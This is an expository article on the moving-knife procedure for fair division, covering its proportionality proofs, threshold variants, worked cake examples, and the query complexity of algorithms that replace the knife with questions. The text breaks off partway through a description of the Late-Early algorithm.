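# The moving-knife procedure for dividing goods: fairness guarantees and use in welfare algorithms

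## The division problem and what counts as fair

The moving-knife procedure is a method for dividing a resource among people who value its parts differently. A referee slides a knife slowly across the resource until someone calls out that the part behind the knife is a fair share. That person takes the part and leaves, and the others continue with the rest. Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier published the procedure in 1961 in the paper *How to Cut a Cake Fairly*. It belongs to the field of fair division, which mathematicians, economists and computer scientists all study.

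Textbooks use a cake to stand for the resource being divided. *Equilibrium Analysis in Cake Cutting* (Brânzei and Miltersen, 2013) lists land, time and computer memory as examples. If everyone valued every part alike, equal-sized pieces would be fair. But people value parts differently, which can help satisfy everyone. If one person wants only the frosting and another wants everything except the frosting, both can have all they care about. The mathematician Alan Taylor, profiled in Discover's *Dividing the Spoils*, credits this observation to Hugo Steinhaus, the Polish mathematician who started the modern subject in the 1940s.

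### A cake, and a set of goods

Let the cake be the interval from 0 to 1, and let n people, the agents, divide it. Each agent i has a value density vᵢ, a non-negative function that describes how much she cares about the cake around each point. Her value for the stretch from a to b is the area under the density:

Vᵢ([a, b]) = ∫ₐᵇ vᵢ(x) dx.

The function Vᵢ is her valuation. By convention the whole cake is worth 1 to everyone.

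Suppose a cake is chocolate on the left half and vanilla on the right. Ann likes both equally, so her density is 1 everywhere. Bob likes only chocolate, so his density is 2 on the left half and 0 on the right. Carol likes only vanilla, so her density is 0 on the left half and 2 on the right. The stretch from 0 to 1/4 is worth 1/4 to Ann, 1/2 to Bob and nothing to Carol. A piece may consist of several separate intervals, and a piece that is a single interval is called connected.

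These valuations are additive, meaning the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its separate parts. This is restrictive because additive valuations cannot describe, for example, someone who needs a plot of land large enough for a house and finds two half-plots at opposite ends of a village nearly worthless.

The procedure also relies on continuity. Let F(x) be an agent's value for everything to the left of x. As x moves from 0 to 1, F rises from 0 to 1 and never falls. If F jumped at some point, the size of the jump would be the value of that single point. When the valuation has a density, single points are worth nothing, so F has no jumps. By the intermediate-value theorem, F takes every value between 0 and 1, so a knife moving from the left can stop where the agent values the piece behind it at exactly 1/2, 1/7, or any other fraction. *On Hierarchies of Fairness Notions in Cake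 Cutting* (2025) includes this property in its definition of a valuation, requiring that for any interval and any fraction, some cut leaves exactly that fraction of the interval's value on the left.

If a single point of the cake can have positive value, there may be no place to stop the knife where an agent values the left part at exactly 1/2. For example, if a cherry at the midpoint is worth 0.4 to her and the other 0.6 is spread evenly over the cake, she values the left part at 0.3 as the knife reaches the cherry and at 0.7 just past it.

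In two dimensions, it is not enough that no single point has value, as Hill and Morrison (2008) point out in *Counterexamples in the Theory of Fair Division*. In their example, everyone values only the thin line of frosting along the top edge of a square cake, and values it evenly. If a horizontal knife moves down from the top, it crosses all the frosting at once, everyone calls out at the same time, and one person gets all of it. A knife at any other angle works. The problem does not arise when the cake is an interval and each person's values have a density.

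A density may be zero over a whole stretch, as Carol's is over the chocolate. F is then constant there, so many cuts give the same value. Some theorems exclude this case by requiring every density to be positive everywhere. Hill and Morrison object that this requirement is more restrictive than it looks, since it forces every agent to like chocolate and every other ingredient. The moving-knife procedure works without this assumption, provided that values are additive, non-negative and continuous in the direction the knife travels.

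Many things do not come as cakes. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, uses a book as the example of an indivisible good: it makes sense only to give it whole to one agent. The general model is a set of m such goods, and an agent's share is a bundle, meaning the set of goods she receives. A valuation now gives a number for every possible bundle. With 20 goods there are more than a million bundles, so writing down a general valuation is hopeless, whereas an additive one needs just 20 numbers, one for each good. Endriss has a small example of how additivity can fail. An agent values four goods at 5, 23, 10 and 1 and adds these up for every bundle except the full set, which she values at 100 instead of 39. (Researchers also study weaker conditions, such as subadditive valuations, under which two sets together are worth at most the sum of their separate values.)

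When goods can't be divided, value no longer grows continuously. MacTutor's *Knaster*, an article on a related method for dividing inheritances, gives an example in which four children inherit a house, a boat and a car. One of them, David, values the house at £230,000, the boat at £61,000 and the car at £8,200. The total is £299,200, so his fair share is a quarter of that, £74,800. If the goods are added to a pile one at a time, starting with the car and then the boat, David's value for the pile rises from £8,200 to £69,200, and then to £299,200 when the house is added. It jumps past his fair share, just as the value jumped past 1/2 when the knife reached the cherry.

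The mathematician Bronisław Knaster proposed adding money, which is divisible. The heirs submit sealed bids, the highest bidder for each item gets it, and cash payments balance the shares. David receives £79,700 and no item. Without cash, at least one heir would get nothing under any rule, because there are three goods and four heirs.

### Two meanings of fair

Suppose a division gives agent i the piece (or bundle) Xᵢ. The older and more basic test of fairness is proportionality, which *Fair and Square* (2017) traces to Steinhaus. A division is proportional if each of the n agents gets at least 1/n of the total by her own valuation:

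Vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ 1/n for every agent i.

It is envy-free if no agent values another's share above her own:

Vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(Xⱼ) for all agents i and j.

To check proportionality, an agent compares the value of her own share with the value of the whole. To check for envy, she must look at everyone else's shares too. But as Endriss notes, envy-freeness requires her to know only which share she prefers, not by how much. Neither test compares one person's enjoyment with another's, so setting each agent's total value to 1 does not affect the results.

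Envy-freeness is the stronger of the two, provided that the agents hand out everything and that valuations are additive. The proof takes two lines. Because the shares make up the whole cake, agent i's values for them add up to 1:

Vᵢ(X₁) + Vᵢ(X₂) + … + Vᵢ(Xₙ) = 1.

Agent i's values for the n shares average 1/n. If she envies nobody, her own share has the largest of these values, which is at least the average, so Vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ 1/n.

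An envy-free division can still give people less than their fair share if some of the cake is left over or if values aren't additive. If the whole cake is thrown away, nobody envies anybody, but nobody has a fair share. If two people each value a single glove at 1 and the pair at 10, giving them one glove each creates no envy but leaves each person with a tenth of the total value instead of half.

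For two agents with additive valuations, a division is proportional exactly when it is envy-free, a fact that Endriss sets as an exercise. If Ann values her share at 1/2 or more, she values the other person's share at 1/2 or less, so she does not envy him. Cut-and-choose guarantees both properties. One person cuts the cake into two parts that she values equally and the other takes the part he prefers, so neither envies the other. *Fair and Square* finds an allusion to this ancient method in Genesis 13.

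With three agents, a proportional division may not be envy-free. An agent may value her share at more than a third of the cake and still think another agent got more, because she may value the other two shares unequally. Discover gives an example, agent 1 in the table below, who values the three shares at 11/30, 12/30 and 7/30. Agent 3 cut the cake into what he regards as equal thirds, agent 2 chose first and agent 1 chose next. Agent 2's numbers are invented to complete the example.

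| | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share | Agent 3's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to agent 1 | **11/30** | 12/30 | 7/30 |
| Value to agent 2 | 9/30 | **13/30** | 8/30 |
| Value to agent 3 | 10/30 | 10/30 | **10/30** |

Every bold number is at least 10/30, so the division is proportional, but agent 1 envies agent 2. Agents 1 and 2 both like the middle piece best and only one of them can have it, so removing the envy requires changing the cuts rather than just reassigning the same three pieces.

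When goods are indivisible, sometimes no allocation satisfies even proportionality, the weaker test. If two agents both want a single good, the one who doesn't get it receives less than half of its value and envies the other.

Neither proportionality nor envy-freeness rules out waste. In another of Hill and Morrison's examples, one agent values the cake evenly, while the other values only the leftmost and rightmost quarters, equally. If the first agent cuts at the middle, each gets exactly half by his own valuation, so the division is proportional and envy-free. If the second agent instead gets only the leftmost quarter, he still has 1/2, but the first agent's share rises to 3/4. Measures of welfare, such as Nash welfare (the geometric mean of the agents' values), exist partly to detect this kind of waste.

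### From the last diminisher to the knife

During the Second World War, Steinhaus asked whether cut-and-choose could be extended to more than two people. He found a method for three but could not extend it to four, so he put the problem to colleagues, according to *Cake-Division Procedures*, a Macmillan textbook chapter. Knaster and Stefan Banach solved it for any number of people in the mid-1940s. Steinhaus described both methods in a short 1948 paper, according to Science News Explores' *Cake-cutting math offers lessons that go far beyond dessert plates*.

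Banach and Knaster's procedure is called "last diminisher". The n agents take turns in some order, and the first cuts a piece that she values at 1/n of the cake. Each of the others in turn may trim the piece or leave it alone. The last agent to cut or trim the piece must take it and leave. The trimmings go back to the cake, and the remaining agents start again with what is left. When two agents remain, they use cut-and-choose.

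An agent can guarantee herself 1/n by trimming the piece to exactly 1/n if she values it at more than that when it reaches her, and otherwise passing. If she is the last to cut the piece, she gets 1/n. If somebody else takes it, it is worth at most 1/n to her, because it was worth no more than that when it left her hands and could only shrink afterwards. So by her valuation, at least (n − 1)/n of the cake remains for n − 1 people. Another round without her leaves at least (n − 2)/n for n − 2 people, and so on, until two people have at least 2/n between them, half of which is at least 1/n. She gets her share however the other agents behave, even if they are confused or conspiring against her.

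If Ann, Carol and Bob go in that order and all cuts start from the left end, Ann first cuts at 1/3. Carol passes because the piece is all chocolate, which is worth nothing to her. Bob values the piece at 2/3, so he trims it back to 1/6, where it is worth 1/3 to him, and takes it. Ann and Carol then share the stretch from 1/6 to 1. Ann cuts it in the middle, at 7/12, and Carol takes the right-hand part. By their own valuations, Ann has 5/12, Carol has 5/6 and Bob has 1/3, so all three have at least a third. However, Bob values Ann's piece, which includes the rest of the chocolate, at 2/3.

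When the cake is an interval, trimming finds the leftmost of the agents' marks. Each agent's mark is the point at which the cake to its left is worth 1/3 to her: 1/6 for Bob, 1/3 for Ann and 2/3 for Carol. The agent with the leftmost mark gets the first piece, whatever the order of play. A knife moving right from the left end finds the same point without trimming, and Dubins and Spanier presented the idea in this form in 1961.

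In *Counterexamples in Cake-Cutting*, Hill (2008) criticizes other mathematicians for attributing the moving knife to Dubins and Spanier, who themselves introduced it as "in essence" the solution of Banach and Knaster. Later that year, Hill and Morrison more gently called the knife a continuous version of the discrete procedure. That seems about right, since Dubins and Spanier added the knife to Banach and Knaster's idea.

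## How the moving knife works and why everyone gets a proportional share

The procedure has four rules.

1. The referee puts the knife at the left end of the cake and moves it slowly to the right.
2. Any agent may call out at any moment. The referee then stops and cuts, and the caller takes everything the knife has passed and leaves.
3. If several agents call at the same moment, the referee gives the piece to any one of them.
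4. The other agents repeat the procedure on the remaining cake, with the knife starting from the last cut. When only one agent remains, she takes the rest.

None of these rules specifies when an agent should call. The original 1961 text, which Hill and Morrison reproduce, gives the slice to the first person "to indicate satisfaction" with it, without giving a number. Endriss likewise separates the rules of a procedure from the strategy he recommends to each agent. The distinction matters because a referee can enforce the rules but cannot see whether an agent called at the right moment, since only the agent knows her values.

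The recommended strategy is to call as soon as the piece is a fair share. In the first round that means 1/n of the cake. After the first agent has left, "a fair share" can mean two things. With a fixed threshold, an agent calls in every round when the piece reaches 1/n of the whole original cake. With an updated threshold, she calls when it reaches 1/k of the cake that remains, where k is the number of agents still present:

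fixed: Vᵢ(piece) = 1/n

updated: Vᵢ(piece) = Vᵢ(remaining cake) / k

Authors disagree about which version to credit to Dubins and Spanier. *It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, 2025) credits them with the fixed threshold and credits the updated one to a 2022 paper by Ortega and Segal-Halevi. *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (2018) also credits the fixed version to Dubins and Spanier, as do two university courses, Shah's *Fair Division 1* and Hoefer and Varricchio's *The Cake-Cutting Problem*. The latter notes that n stays the original number of agents even after some have left.

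By contrast, Brânzei and Miltersen describe the updated threshold as the classical procedure, as do *A Cryptographic Moving-Knife Cake-Cutting Protocol* (2012) and the lecture notes *Proportional and Envy Free Moving Knife Divisions*. The updated version was therefore in print about a decade before 2022. Either reading is defensible, since the 1961 rules name no threshold, but the two produce different shares, so comparing results across papers requires knowing which one each paper uses.

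### A cake of six segments

Three agents, A, B and C, are dividing a cake that runs from 0 to 6 in six equal segments. Each agent distributes 12 points among the segments and spreads each segment's points evenly within it.

| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Value to B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Value to C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

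A third of the cake is worth 4 points. In the first round, A reaches 4 points when the knife is at 2, while C would reach 4 points at 3⅓ and B at 4. Under either version, A therefore calls first and takes the stretch from 0 to 2.

With fixed thresholds, B and C now each wait for another 4 points, counted from position 2. C gets 1 point from the third segment and 3 from the fourth, so she calls when the knife reaches 4. B has only 2 points by then and would not call until 4½. C takes the stretch from 2 to 4, and B takes the last two segments. A and C each value their own share at 1/3 of the total, and B's share is worth 2/3 to B.

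With updated thresholds, B and C each value the remaining cake at 10 points and wait for half of that, 5 points, since two agents remain. C has 4 points when the knife reaches 4 and needs another third of a segment, so she calls at 4⅓. B would call at 4¾. By their own valuations, C's share is now worth 5/12 of the whole cake and B's is worth 5/9.

Hartman and colleagues describe a third variant, by Bu, Song and Tao, in which every agent marks the whole cake into n parts that it values equally before the knife starts. In round t, the remaining agent whose t-th mark is furthest left takes the cake up to that mark. A's marks are at 2 and 4, B's at 4 and 5, and C's at 3⅓ and 4⅔. A takes the cake up to 2 as before, and then C takes the piece from 2 to 4⅔.

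| Version | First cut | Second cut | A's share | C's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 2 | 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Updated threshold | 2 | 4⅓ | 1/3 | 5/12 | 5/9 |
| Marks in advance | 2 | 4⅔ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 4/9 |

All three divisions are proportional. They differ in how B and C split the surplus that arises because neither cares much for the part A took. (None of this rules out envy: with fixed thresholds, C would rather have B's piece.)

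The knife's direction also affects who gets the surplus. In *A Cryptographic Moving-Knife Cake-Cutting Protocol*, the knife moves from right to left. If it does so here, with fixed thresholds, B calls first at 5, C calls next at 3⅔, and A takes everything to the left of that. B and C then get exactly 1/3 each and A gets 11/18, so the whole surplus goes to A instead of B.

### Why every agent gets her share

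To prove that the fixed version is proportional, follow one agent, i, who calls at 1/n, and suppose that she is still present after r other agents have left with their pieces. None of those pieces was worth more than 1/n to her, because the knife would have had to pass her threshold first and she would have called. (A piece may have been worth exactly 1/n to her, if she called at the same moment as somebody else and the referee chose the other.) By additivity,

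Vᵢ(remaining cake) ≥ 1 − r/n = (n − r)/n.

Suppose r of the n agents have left with pieces and agent i is still present. She values the whole cake at 1 and each piece already taken at no more than 1/n, since she would otherwise have stopped the knife earlier. The remaining cake is therefore worth at least (n − r)/n to her, which is at least 1/n because she is one of the n − r agents present. As the knife crosses the remaining cake, her value for the piece behind it rises continuously from 0 to at least 1/n, so it equals 1/n at some point. Either she takes the piece there and has exactly 1/n, or another agent takes a piece at that point or earlier, and the same argument applies with r + 1 in place of r. If she is still present after n − 1 others have left, she gets the remaining cake, which is worth at least 1/n to her by the same bound. Hoefer and Varricchio use this argument to prove that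 every agent gets a proportional share.

The updated version needs a slightly different claim, which is that whenever k agents are present and i is one of them, the remaining cake is worth at least k/n to her. At the start k = n and the claim says that the whole cake is worth 1. Suppose it holds with k agents present. Her threshold is a kth of the remaining cake, hence at least 1/n, so if she takes the piece she has her share. If another agent takes it, the piece was worth at most a kth of the remaining cake to her, and therefore

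Vᵢ(new remaining cake) ≥ (k − 1)/k × k/n = (k − 1)/n,

which is the claim for k − 1 agents. When she is alone, k = 1 and she gets at least 1/n.

*Proportional and Envy Free Moving Knife Divisions* works through the case of four people. Once Alice has left with a quarter, each of the other three thinks at least 3/4 of the cake remains, and a third of that is at least a quarter. The surplus arises because some of them may think much more than 3/4 remains.

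With updated thresholds, an agent's threshold never falls while she waits. If she values a piece another agent takes at less than her threshold, the average value of the remaining cake per remaining agent goes up for her, and her threshold rises with it. In the example, C valued A's piece at only 2 points, so her threshold rose from 4 points to 5.

The proof is shorter when agents make their marks in advance. If an agent is still present in round t, the last cut was at or to the left of her mark t − 1, because someone else's mark came first. The piece from that cut to her mark t therefore contains everything between those two marks, which is worth 1/n to her.

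All three arguments rely only on what agent i herself does, so the others cannot deprive her of her share, as with the last diminisher. Suppose that B, in the six-segment example, calls too early, when the knife is at 1. He leaves with a twelfth of the cake by his own valuation. His mistake does not reduce A's share and may increase it. With fixed thresholds, she takes the stretch from 1 to 3, which is worth 1/3 to her as before. With updated thresholds, she takes the stretch from 1 to 3½, which is worth 5/12 to her.

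Hill defines a fair procedure as one in which each player can guarantee herself a portion that she values at 1/n or more. A lottery that awards the entire cake to one randomly chosen player has an expected value of 1/n for each player, but it isn't fair by this definition because nobody can guarantee herself anything.

### What the proof needs

The proof requires additivity, continuity, and an agent who follows her own threshold. If any one of these conditions fails, she can end up with less than 1/n.

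The proof relies on additivity when the agent concludes that a lot of cake remains because little has gone. Suppose two people divide a strip of land of length 1. Each wants one large plot and values a plot at the square of its length, so half of the strip is worth only 1/4. Both call when the knife has covered 0.71 of the strip, because a plot of that length is worth 1/2. One of them takes it, and the other gets a plot of length 0.29, which is worth about 0.09 to her. She valued the first plot at exactly 1/2, as in the proof, but because her values are not additive, the remaining plot was not worth the other 1/2.

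If values depart from additivity in the opposite direction, so that they are subadditive, the guarantee survives, because then

Vᵢ(remaining cake) ≥ Vᵢ(whole cake) − Vᵢ(pieces taken),

with the values of the taken pieces added up one by one. Both proofs use additivity only to get this inequality. For example, if the two people value a plot at the square root of its length, they call at 1/4 of the strip, where the value is 1/2, and the one who stays gets a plot worth 0.87. Full additivity is thus more than the procedure requires.

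Hill and Morrison point out that some valuations add up correctly over any finite number of pieces, but after infinitely many cuts the pieces can total less than the whole. This can break fair-division methods that may go on trimming forever. The moving knife stops after n − 1 cuts, so finite additivity is enough.

The cherry at the midpoint of the cake shows why valuations must be continuous. If two agents both value it at 0.6 and spread their other 0.4 evenly over the rest of the cake, both call as the knife passes it, and whoever loses the tie receives 0.2. No cut could give both agents half, because only one can get the cherry.

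In the previous section's frosted cake, by contrast, only the direction of the knife caused the problem. Hill and Morrison cite a theorem that when no single point has value, some direction always works. A direction chosen uniformly at random works with probability 1.

An agent who departs from her own threshold loses the guarantee, though the others keep theirs. If she calls early, she gets a piece worth less than her threshold. If she calls late, she may get more, but someone else may call first. In the six-segment example, suppose A decides in the first round to hold out for 7/12 of the cake, which means waiting until the knife reaches 3½. C calls at 3⅓ and takes everything up to that point. A values the remainder at only 4/9 and has to share it with B. Even if she calls honestly from then on, she ends with 7/36 under fixed thresholds or 2/9 under updated ones, both well below 1/3. If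 she had held out for 1/2 instead, she would have got it, because nobody else calls before 3⅓. Late calling can therefore benefit someone who knows the others' values.

### Cuts, connected pieces and the surplus

Each round except the last ends with one cut, and the last agent takes the remainder, so n agents need n − 1 cuts. No method can use fewer, since each cut through an interval adds only one piece. Every piece is connected because it runs from one cut to the next or to an end of the cake.

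For some goods, such as building land, receiving one connected piece is valuable in itself. Segal-Halevi (2018) observes in *Cake-Cutting with Different Entitlements* that too many cuts may leave each person with a bunch of crumbs.

Making only n − 1 cuts for n agents can rule out better divisions. In an example from Hill and Morrison, three agents each especially like two separate sixths of the cake, and their favourite parts don't overlap. Five cuts can give each agent both of her favourite parts, which together are worth 0.8 to her. The Equitability Procedure, which makes two cuts and tries to give everyone the same value, yields 0.45 each. The moving knife with fixed thresholds gives 1/3 to each of the first two agents and 0.91 to the last. Hill and Morrison call it debatable whether one should insist on n − 1 cuts when a few more would allow a much better division. There seems to be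 little reason to insist on it for cake, but for land it depends on how small the plots would become.

The procedure works on more shapes than the interval model suggests. Hill and Morrison note that the knife need not be straight or stay parallel to itself, and that the cake may have a hole or be in separate pieces. The value of the part behind the knife only has to grow continuously. The pieces people receive are then only as connected as the original cake.

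The first agent to leave always gets exactly 1/n, because the two thresholds coincide in the first round and the knife stops when the piece reaches 1/n for her. She gets no more even when giving her more would hurt the others little or not at all. In an example from Hoefer and Varricchio, agent 1 cares only about the left third of the cake, agent 2 values every part equally, and agent 3 cares only about the right third. With fixed thresholds, agent 1 leaves with the first ninth, worth 1/3 to her, agent 2 takes the stretch from 1/9 to 4/9, and agent 3 receives everything she cares about. If agents 1, 2 and 3 instead took the left, middle and right thirds, agents 2 and 3 would be exactly as well off, and agent 1's share would be worth 1 instead of 1/3.

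With fixed thresholds, as Hartman and colleagues note, the first n − 1 agents each get exactly 1/n, and only the last can get more. Endriss remarks that the agent who takes the last piece is best off, which is true for fixed thresholds but not always for updated ones. Suppose two of three agents value the whole cake evenly, and the other values only the right-hand two thirds, also evenly. One of the first two takes the left-hand third. The remaining agents then both call at the middle of what is left. If the referee gives that piece to the agent who places no value on the left-hand third, she values her share at 1/2, while the last agent values his at only 1/3.

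### Unequal entitlements

The proof of proportionality assumes that everyone waits for the same fraction of the total value, and the guarantee can fail if agents with different entitlements each call at their own. Suppose a will leaves two thirds of a plot to Dana and one third to Eli. Let the plot be the interval from 0 to 1. Dana values all of it evenly, while Eli values only the middle third, also evenly. Eli calls at 4/9, where the piece contains a third of the value for him, and takes everything up to that point. Dana is left with 5/9, which is less than her 2/3. She valued Eli's piece at 4/9, more than his entitlement, but had no reason to call because she was waiting for 2/3.

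The standard remedy is to split people into agents with equal claims. Two agents with Dana's values take Dana's place, so that three agents each claim a third, and the procedure runs as before with fixed thresholds. One Dana takes the piece from 0 to 1/3, Eli takes the piece from 1/3 to 4/9, and the other Dana takes the rest. By their own valuations, Eli gets his third and Dana gets 8/9 in total.

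However, Dana's land is now unavoidably in two parts. A single cut would give Eli one end of the plot, and he would have to take more than a third of the plot before reaching anything he wanted. Segal-Halevi proves that n agents with unequal entitlements may need at least 2n − 2 cuts, twice as many as with equal entitlements, and that on the order of n log n cuts are always enough.

The splitting trick can require far more than that. Brandl and Mackenzie (2026), in *Dividing a Cake for the Irrationally Entitled*, call the number of clones it needs the "clonage", which is the least common denominator of the entitlements. Dividing a cake between two people in the ratio 501 to 499 therefore takes 1,000 clones and up to 999 cuts. Brandl and Mackenzie quote Steinhaus's 1948 remark that slight modifications would extend Banach and Knaster's method to unequal shares if the shares were rational,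 and they presume he had clones in mind.

If an entitlement is irrational, no finite number of clones can represent it exactly. Brandl and Mackenzie imagine a will under which the child's share must equal the ratio of the grandchild's share to the child's. The child's share x then satisfies 1 − x = x², which makes it about 61.8%. Several known methods always finish such a division eventually, but none has a fixed limit on the number of questions it asks the agents. Brandl and Mackenzie prove that if a mediator learns the agents' values only by asking them to mark cuts and appraise pieces, no limit is high enough for all valuations.

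## Replacing the knife by questions

As the knife moves continuously, every agent has to judge the piece behind it at infinitely many positions. The procedure is therefore not an algorithm in the usual sense, since a computer needs a procedure that ends after finitely many steps. Comparing how many steps different procedures take also requires a definition of a step.

Most researchers use the rule that Jack Robertson and William Webb proposed in the 1990s and that Woeginger and Sgall refined in *On the Complexity of Cake Cutting*. The Robertson–Webb model lets the referee ask agent i two kinds of question. In Shah's notation they are:

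Cutᵢ(x, α) = the point y at which Vᵢ([x, y]) = α

Evalᵢ(x, y) = Vᵢ([x, y])

In a cut query, an agent says how far a piece that starts at x must reach to be worth α to her. In an evaluation query, she says how much the piece from x to y is worth to her. The points x and y must be ends of the cake or answers to earlier cut queries. If an agent places no value on some stretch, several points may fit a cut query, and she names the leftmost.

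In a cut query, the agent only makes a mark, and the referee makes the actual cuts once he knows the division. All the methods for proportional division described below can end with n − 1 actual cuts, however many marks they use.

The referee's questions are restricted to rule out tricks such as the "cheating" method that Woeginger and Sgall describe. In this method, each agent encodes all n − 1 of her marks in the digits of a single number and cuts the cake at that position. The referee decodes the numbers, works out a fair division and then asks for the n − 1 real cuts, so 2n − 1 cuts are enough. The Robertson–Webb model prevents this because the answer to a cut query must be the point where the agent's value reaches α.

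The model also assumes that every agent is honest, but honest agents get their fair shares even if others lie. If a liar's answers fit some valuation, she gets a fair share by that valuation and has no grounds for complaint. If her answers contradict one another, the referee replaces them with consistent ones.

### One mark per agent in each round

To replace one sweep of the knife, the referee asks each remaining agent to mark where the piece would reach her threshold. The agent with the leftmost mark, who would have called first, gets the piece up to her mark and leaves.

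In the six-segment example with fixed thresholds, three cut queries in the first round and two in the second give the same division as the knife. Updated thresholds also require evaluation queries, because the referee must first learn how much each agent values the remaining cake.

With k agents present, a round takes k cut queries. The last agent simply takes the rest, so the total is

n + (n − 1) + … + 2 = n(n + 1)/2 − 1.

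With questions in place of the knife, the procedure takes 35 queries for eight agents and 524,799 for 1,024. Agents also reveal more about their preferences. An agent who stays silent while the knife moves shows only that her mark lies further on, but to answer a cut query she must disclose where it is.

### The halving method of Even and Paz

The number of queries grows with the square of n because the procedure queries all the remaining agents in each round and removes only one. In 1984 Shimon Even and Azaria Paz found a method that needs fewer queries. If n is a power of two, it works as follows.

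1. Each agent marks the point that divides the cake into two halves of equal value to her.
2. The referee divides the cake at the (n/2)-th mark from the left.
3. The n/2 agents with the leftmost marks share the left part, and the others share the right part.
4. Each group repeats the procedure on its own part until every agent is alone with a piece.

Suppose a fourth agent, D, joins the six-segment example and gives the segments 4, 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 points. The second of the four first-round marks is at 3, so D and A share the left half of the cake, and C and B share the right half.

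| Agent | First mark | Second mark | Share | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1½ | 1⅛ | 0 to 1⅛ | 3/8 |
| A | 3 | 1½ | 1⅛ to 3 | 5/16 |
| C | 4 | 4½ | 3 to 4½ | 3/8 |
| B | 4½ | 4⅞ | 4½ to 6 | 1/2 |

With four agents, each gets at least a quarter of the cake by her own valuation. An agent who goes left marked her halfway point at or before the dividing point, so she values the left part at half the cake or more, and only half of the agents share it. The same holds for agents who go right. With n agents, the part an agent shares is therefore always worth at least 1/n of the cake per person by her own valuation.

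Each round takes one cut query per agent and halves the size of the groups, so log₂ n rounds and n log₂ n queries are enough. Eight agents need 24 queries, and 1,024 agents need 10,240, about a fiftieth of the number needed to simulate the knife.

When n is odd, the groups can't be equal. In *Divide-and-conquer*, Brams, Jones and Klamler (2010) have seven agents each mark the point with 3/7 of the value to its left, then send three agents left and four right. They cut between the third and fourth marks rather than at one of them, which usually gives agents on both sides a little extra value. With three agents and cuts at the marks, halving is the same as the moving knife with updated thresholds. Halving also limits how many others an agent can envy, as the next section explains.

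### Why about n log n questions are necessary

Woeginger and Sgall proved that if every agent must receive a connected piece, no deterministic method can use far fewer questions than Even and Paz's. In their proof, the agents' valuations encode an ordering of the agents that the method must find.

An agent's i-th mark is the point where her value from the left end reaches i/n. In the hard cakes, all the agents' first marks lie in one tiny cluster, all their second marks in another cluster further right, and so on. The hidden order determines the arrangement within each cluster. In the i-th cluster, agents before the i-th agent in the order have their marks to the left of hers, and agents after her have theirs to the right. Each agent's value lies in narrow spikes around her marks.

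The only proportional division into connected pieces then follows the hidden order. In any other division, some agent Q gets the i-th piece and some agent P gets the next one, although P's place in the hidden order is i or earlier and Q's is i or later. P's i-th mark therefore lies to the left of Q's i-th mark. Q's piece must extend at least to Q's i-th mark, and P's piece must start no later than P's i-th mark, so no single cut between the two pieces can satisfy both agents.

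A method that divides these cakes fairly must therefore discover which of the n! possible orders is the true one. A question about an agent's i-th mark reveals at most whether her place is before i, exactly i or after i. With three possible outcomes per question, q questions can distinguish at most 3^q orders, so some cake requires at least log₃(n!) questions. This number grows in proportion to n log n. For 1,024 agents it is about 5,500, a little over half the number that halving uses.

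The proof fails when agents may receive several separate intervals, because the referee can then give each agent two of her spikes using a number of cut queries proportional to n. Edmonds and Pruhs (2011), in *Cake Cutting Really Is Not a Piece of Cake*, closed this gap with a different family of cakes. Fewer than n/2 agents can get pieces wider than 2/n, so more than half need a piece that is both thin (total width at most 2/n) and rich (value at least 1/n).

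To make such pieces hard to find, Edmonds and Pruhs divide the cake into three equal parts, one holding half the value and the other two a quarter each. They divide each part the same way until the parts have width 2/n. A thin part is rich only if it lies in the half-value third at more than about four levels out of ten. An imaginary opponent answers the questions and decides as late as possible where the valuable thirds are, placing whatever the referee asks about in poor thirds. Each question then uncovers at most two valuable thirds on the way down to any thin part. There are about log₃ n levels, so finding a rich thin part takes a number of questions proportional to log n, and more than half of the agents need such a part. The bound holds even if the method guarantees each agent only a hundredth of her fair share.

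This opponent's strategy does not work against randomized methods. If an agent divides the cake into n stretches that she values equally, their widths average 1/n, so at least half of them are thin, and a random choice will probably find one. Arndt, Pruhs and Tran (2026) proved in *An Ω(n log n) Randomized Lower Bound for Cutting a Cake* that, for connected pieces, randomized methods also need on the order of n log n questions. It is not known whether they can do better with disconnected pieces.

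All of these counts assume exact answers, which are hard to give when, for example, heirs appraise an estate. Edmonds and Pruhs point out that small errors multiply over the log₂ n rounds of the halving method, whereas the slower method of removing one agent at a time introduces only one error. If each mark may be off by a factor of 1.05, eight agents are guaranteed only about 86% of a fair share with halving, compared with 95% with the slower method. For a small group of people, this stronger guarantee may justify the knife's extra questions.

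### Fewer marks, more evaluations

Even and Paz counted only cut queries. They also found a randomized method whose average number of cut queries grows in proportion to n, and conjectured that no deterministic method could match it. Robertson and Webb wrote in 1998 that they would "place our money against finding a substantial improvement" on n log₂ n. Woeginger and Sgall came close to such an improvement with an approximate method that guarantees each agent 90% of a fair share using at most 20(n − 1) cut queries.

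Arndt, Im and colleagues (2026), in *No, Cake Cutting Really is a Piece of Cake*, disproved the conjecture. Their deterministic Late-Early algorithm guarantees every agent a full proportional share with O(n) cut queries and O(n²) evaluation queries, where O(n) means at most a constant multiple of n. They had first tried to prove the conjecture, and succeeded for methods that query all the agents about one position before moving on to another, as the last diminisher and Even–Paz do. The argument failed for methods that query one agent about many positions, so they looked for an algorithm of that kind.

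An agent's j-th mark is early if it is among the j leftmost of all the agents' j-th marks, and late otherwise. If one agent, Ann, has an early first mark, it is the leftmost, and she takes the first piece as she would with the moving knife. If her (n − 1)-th mark is late, it is the rightmost, and she takes the last piece. Otherwise her first mark is late and her last is early, so for some j her j-th mark is late and her (j + 1)-th is early.

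The stretch between those two marks is worth 1/n to Ann. Because her j-th mark is late, at least j other agents have their j-th marks at or to the left of it, so they value the cake to the left of her stretch at j/n or more. Because her (j + 1)-th mark is early, at least n − j − 1 others value the cake to the right of her stretch at (n − j − 1)/n or more. In the simplest case, Ann takes her stretch and the others split into groups of j and n − j − 1.

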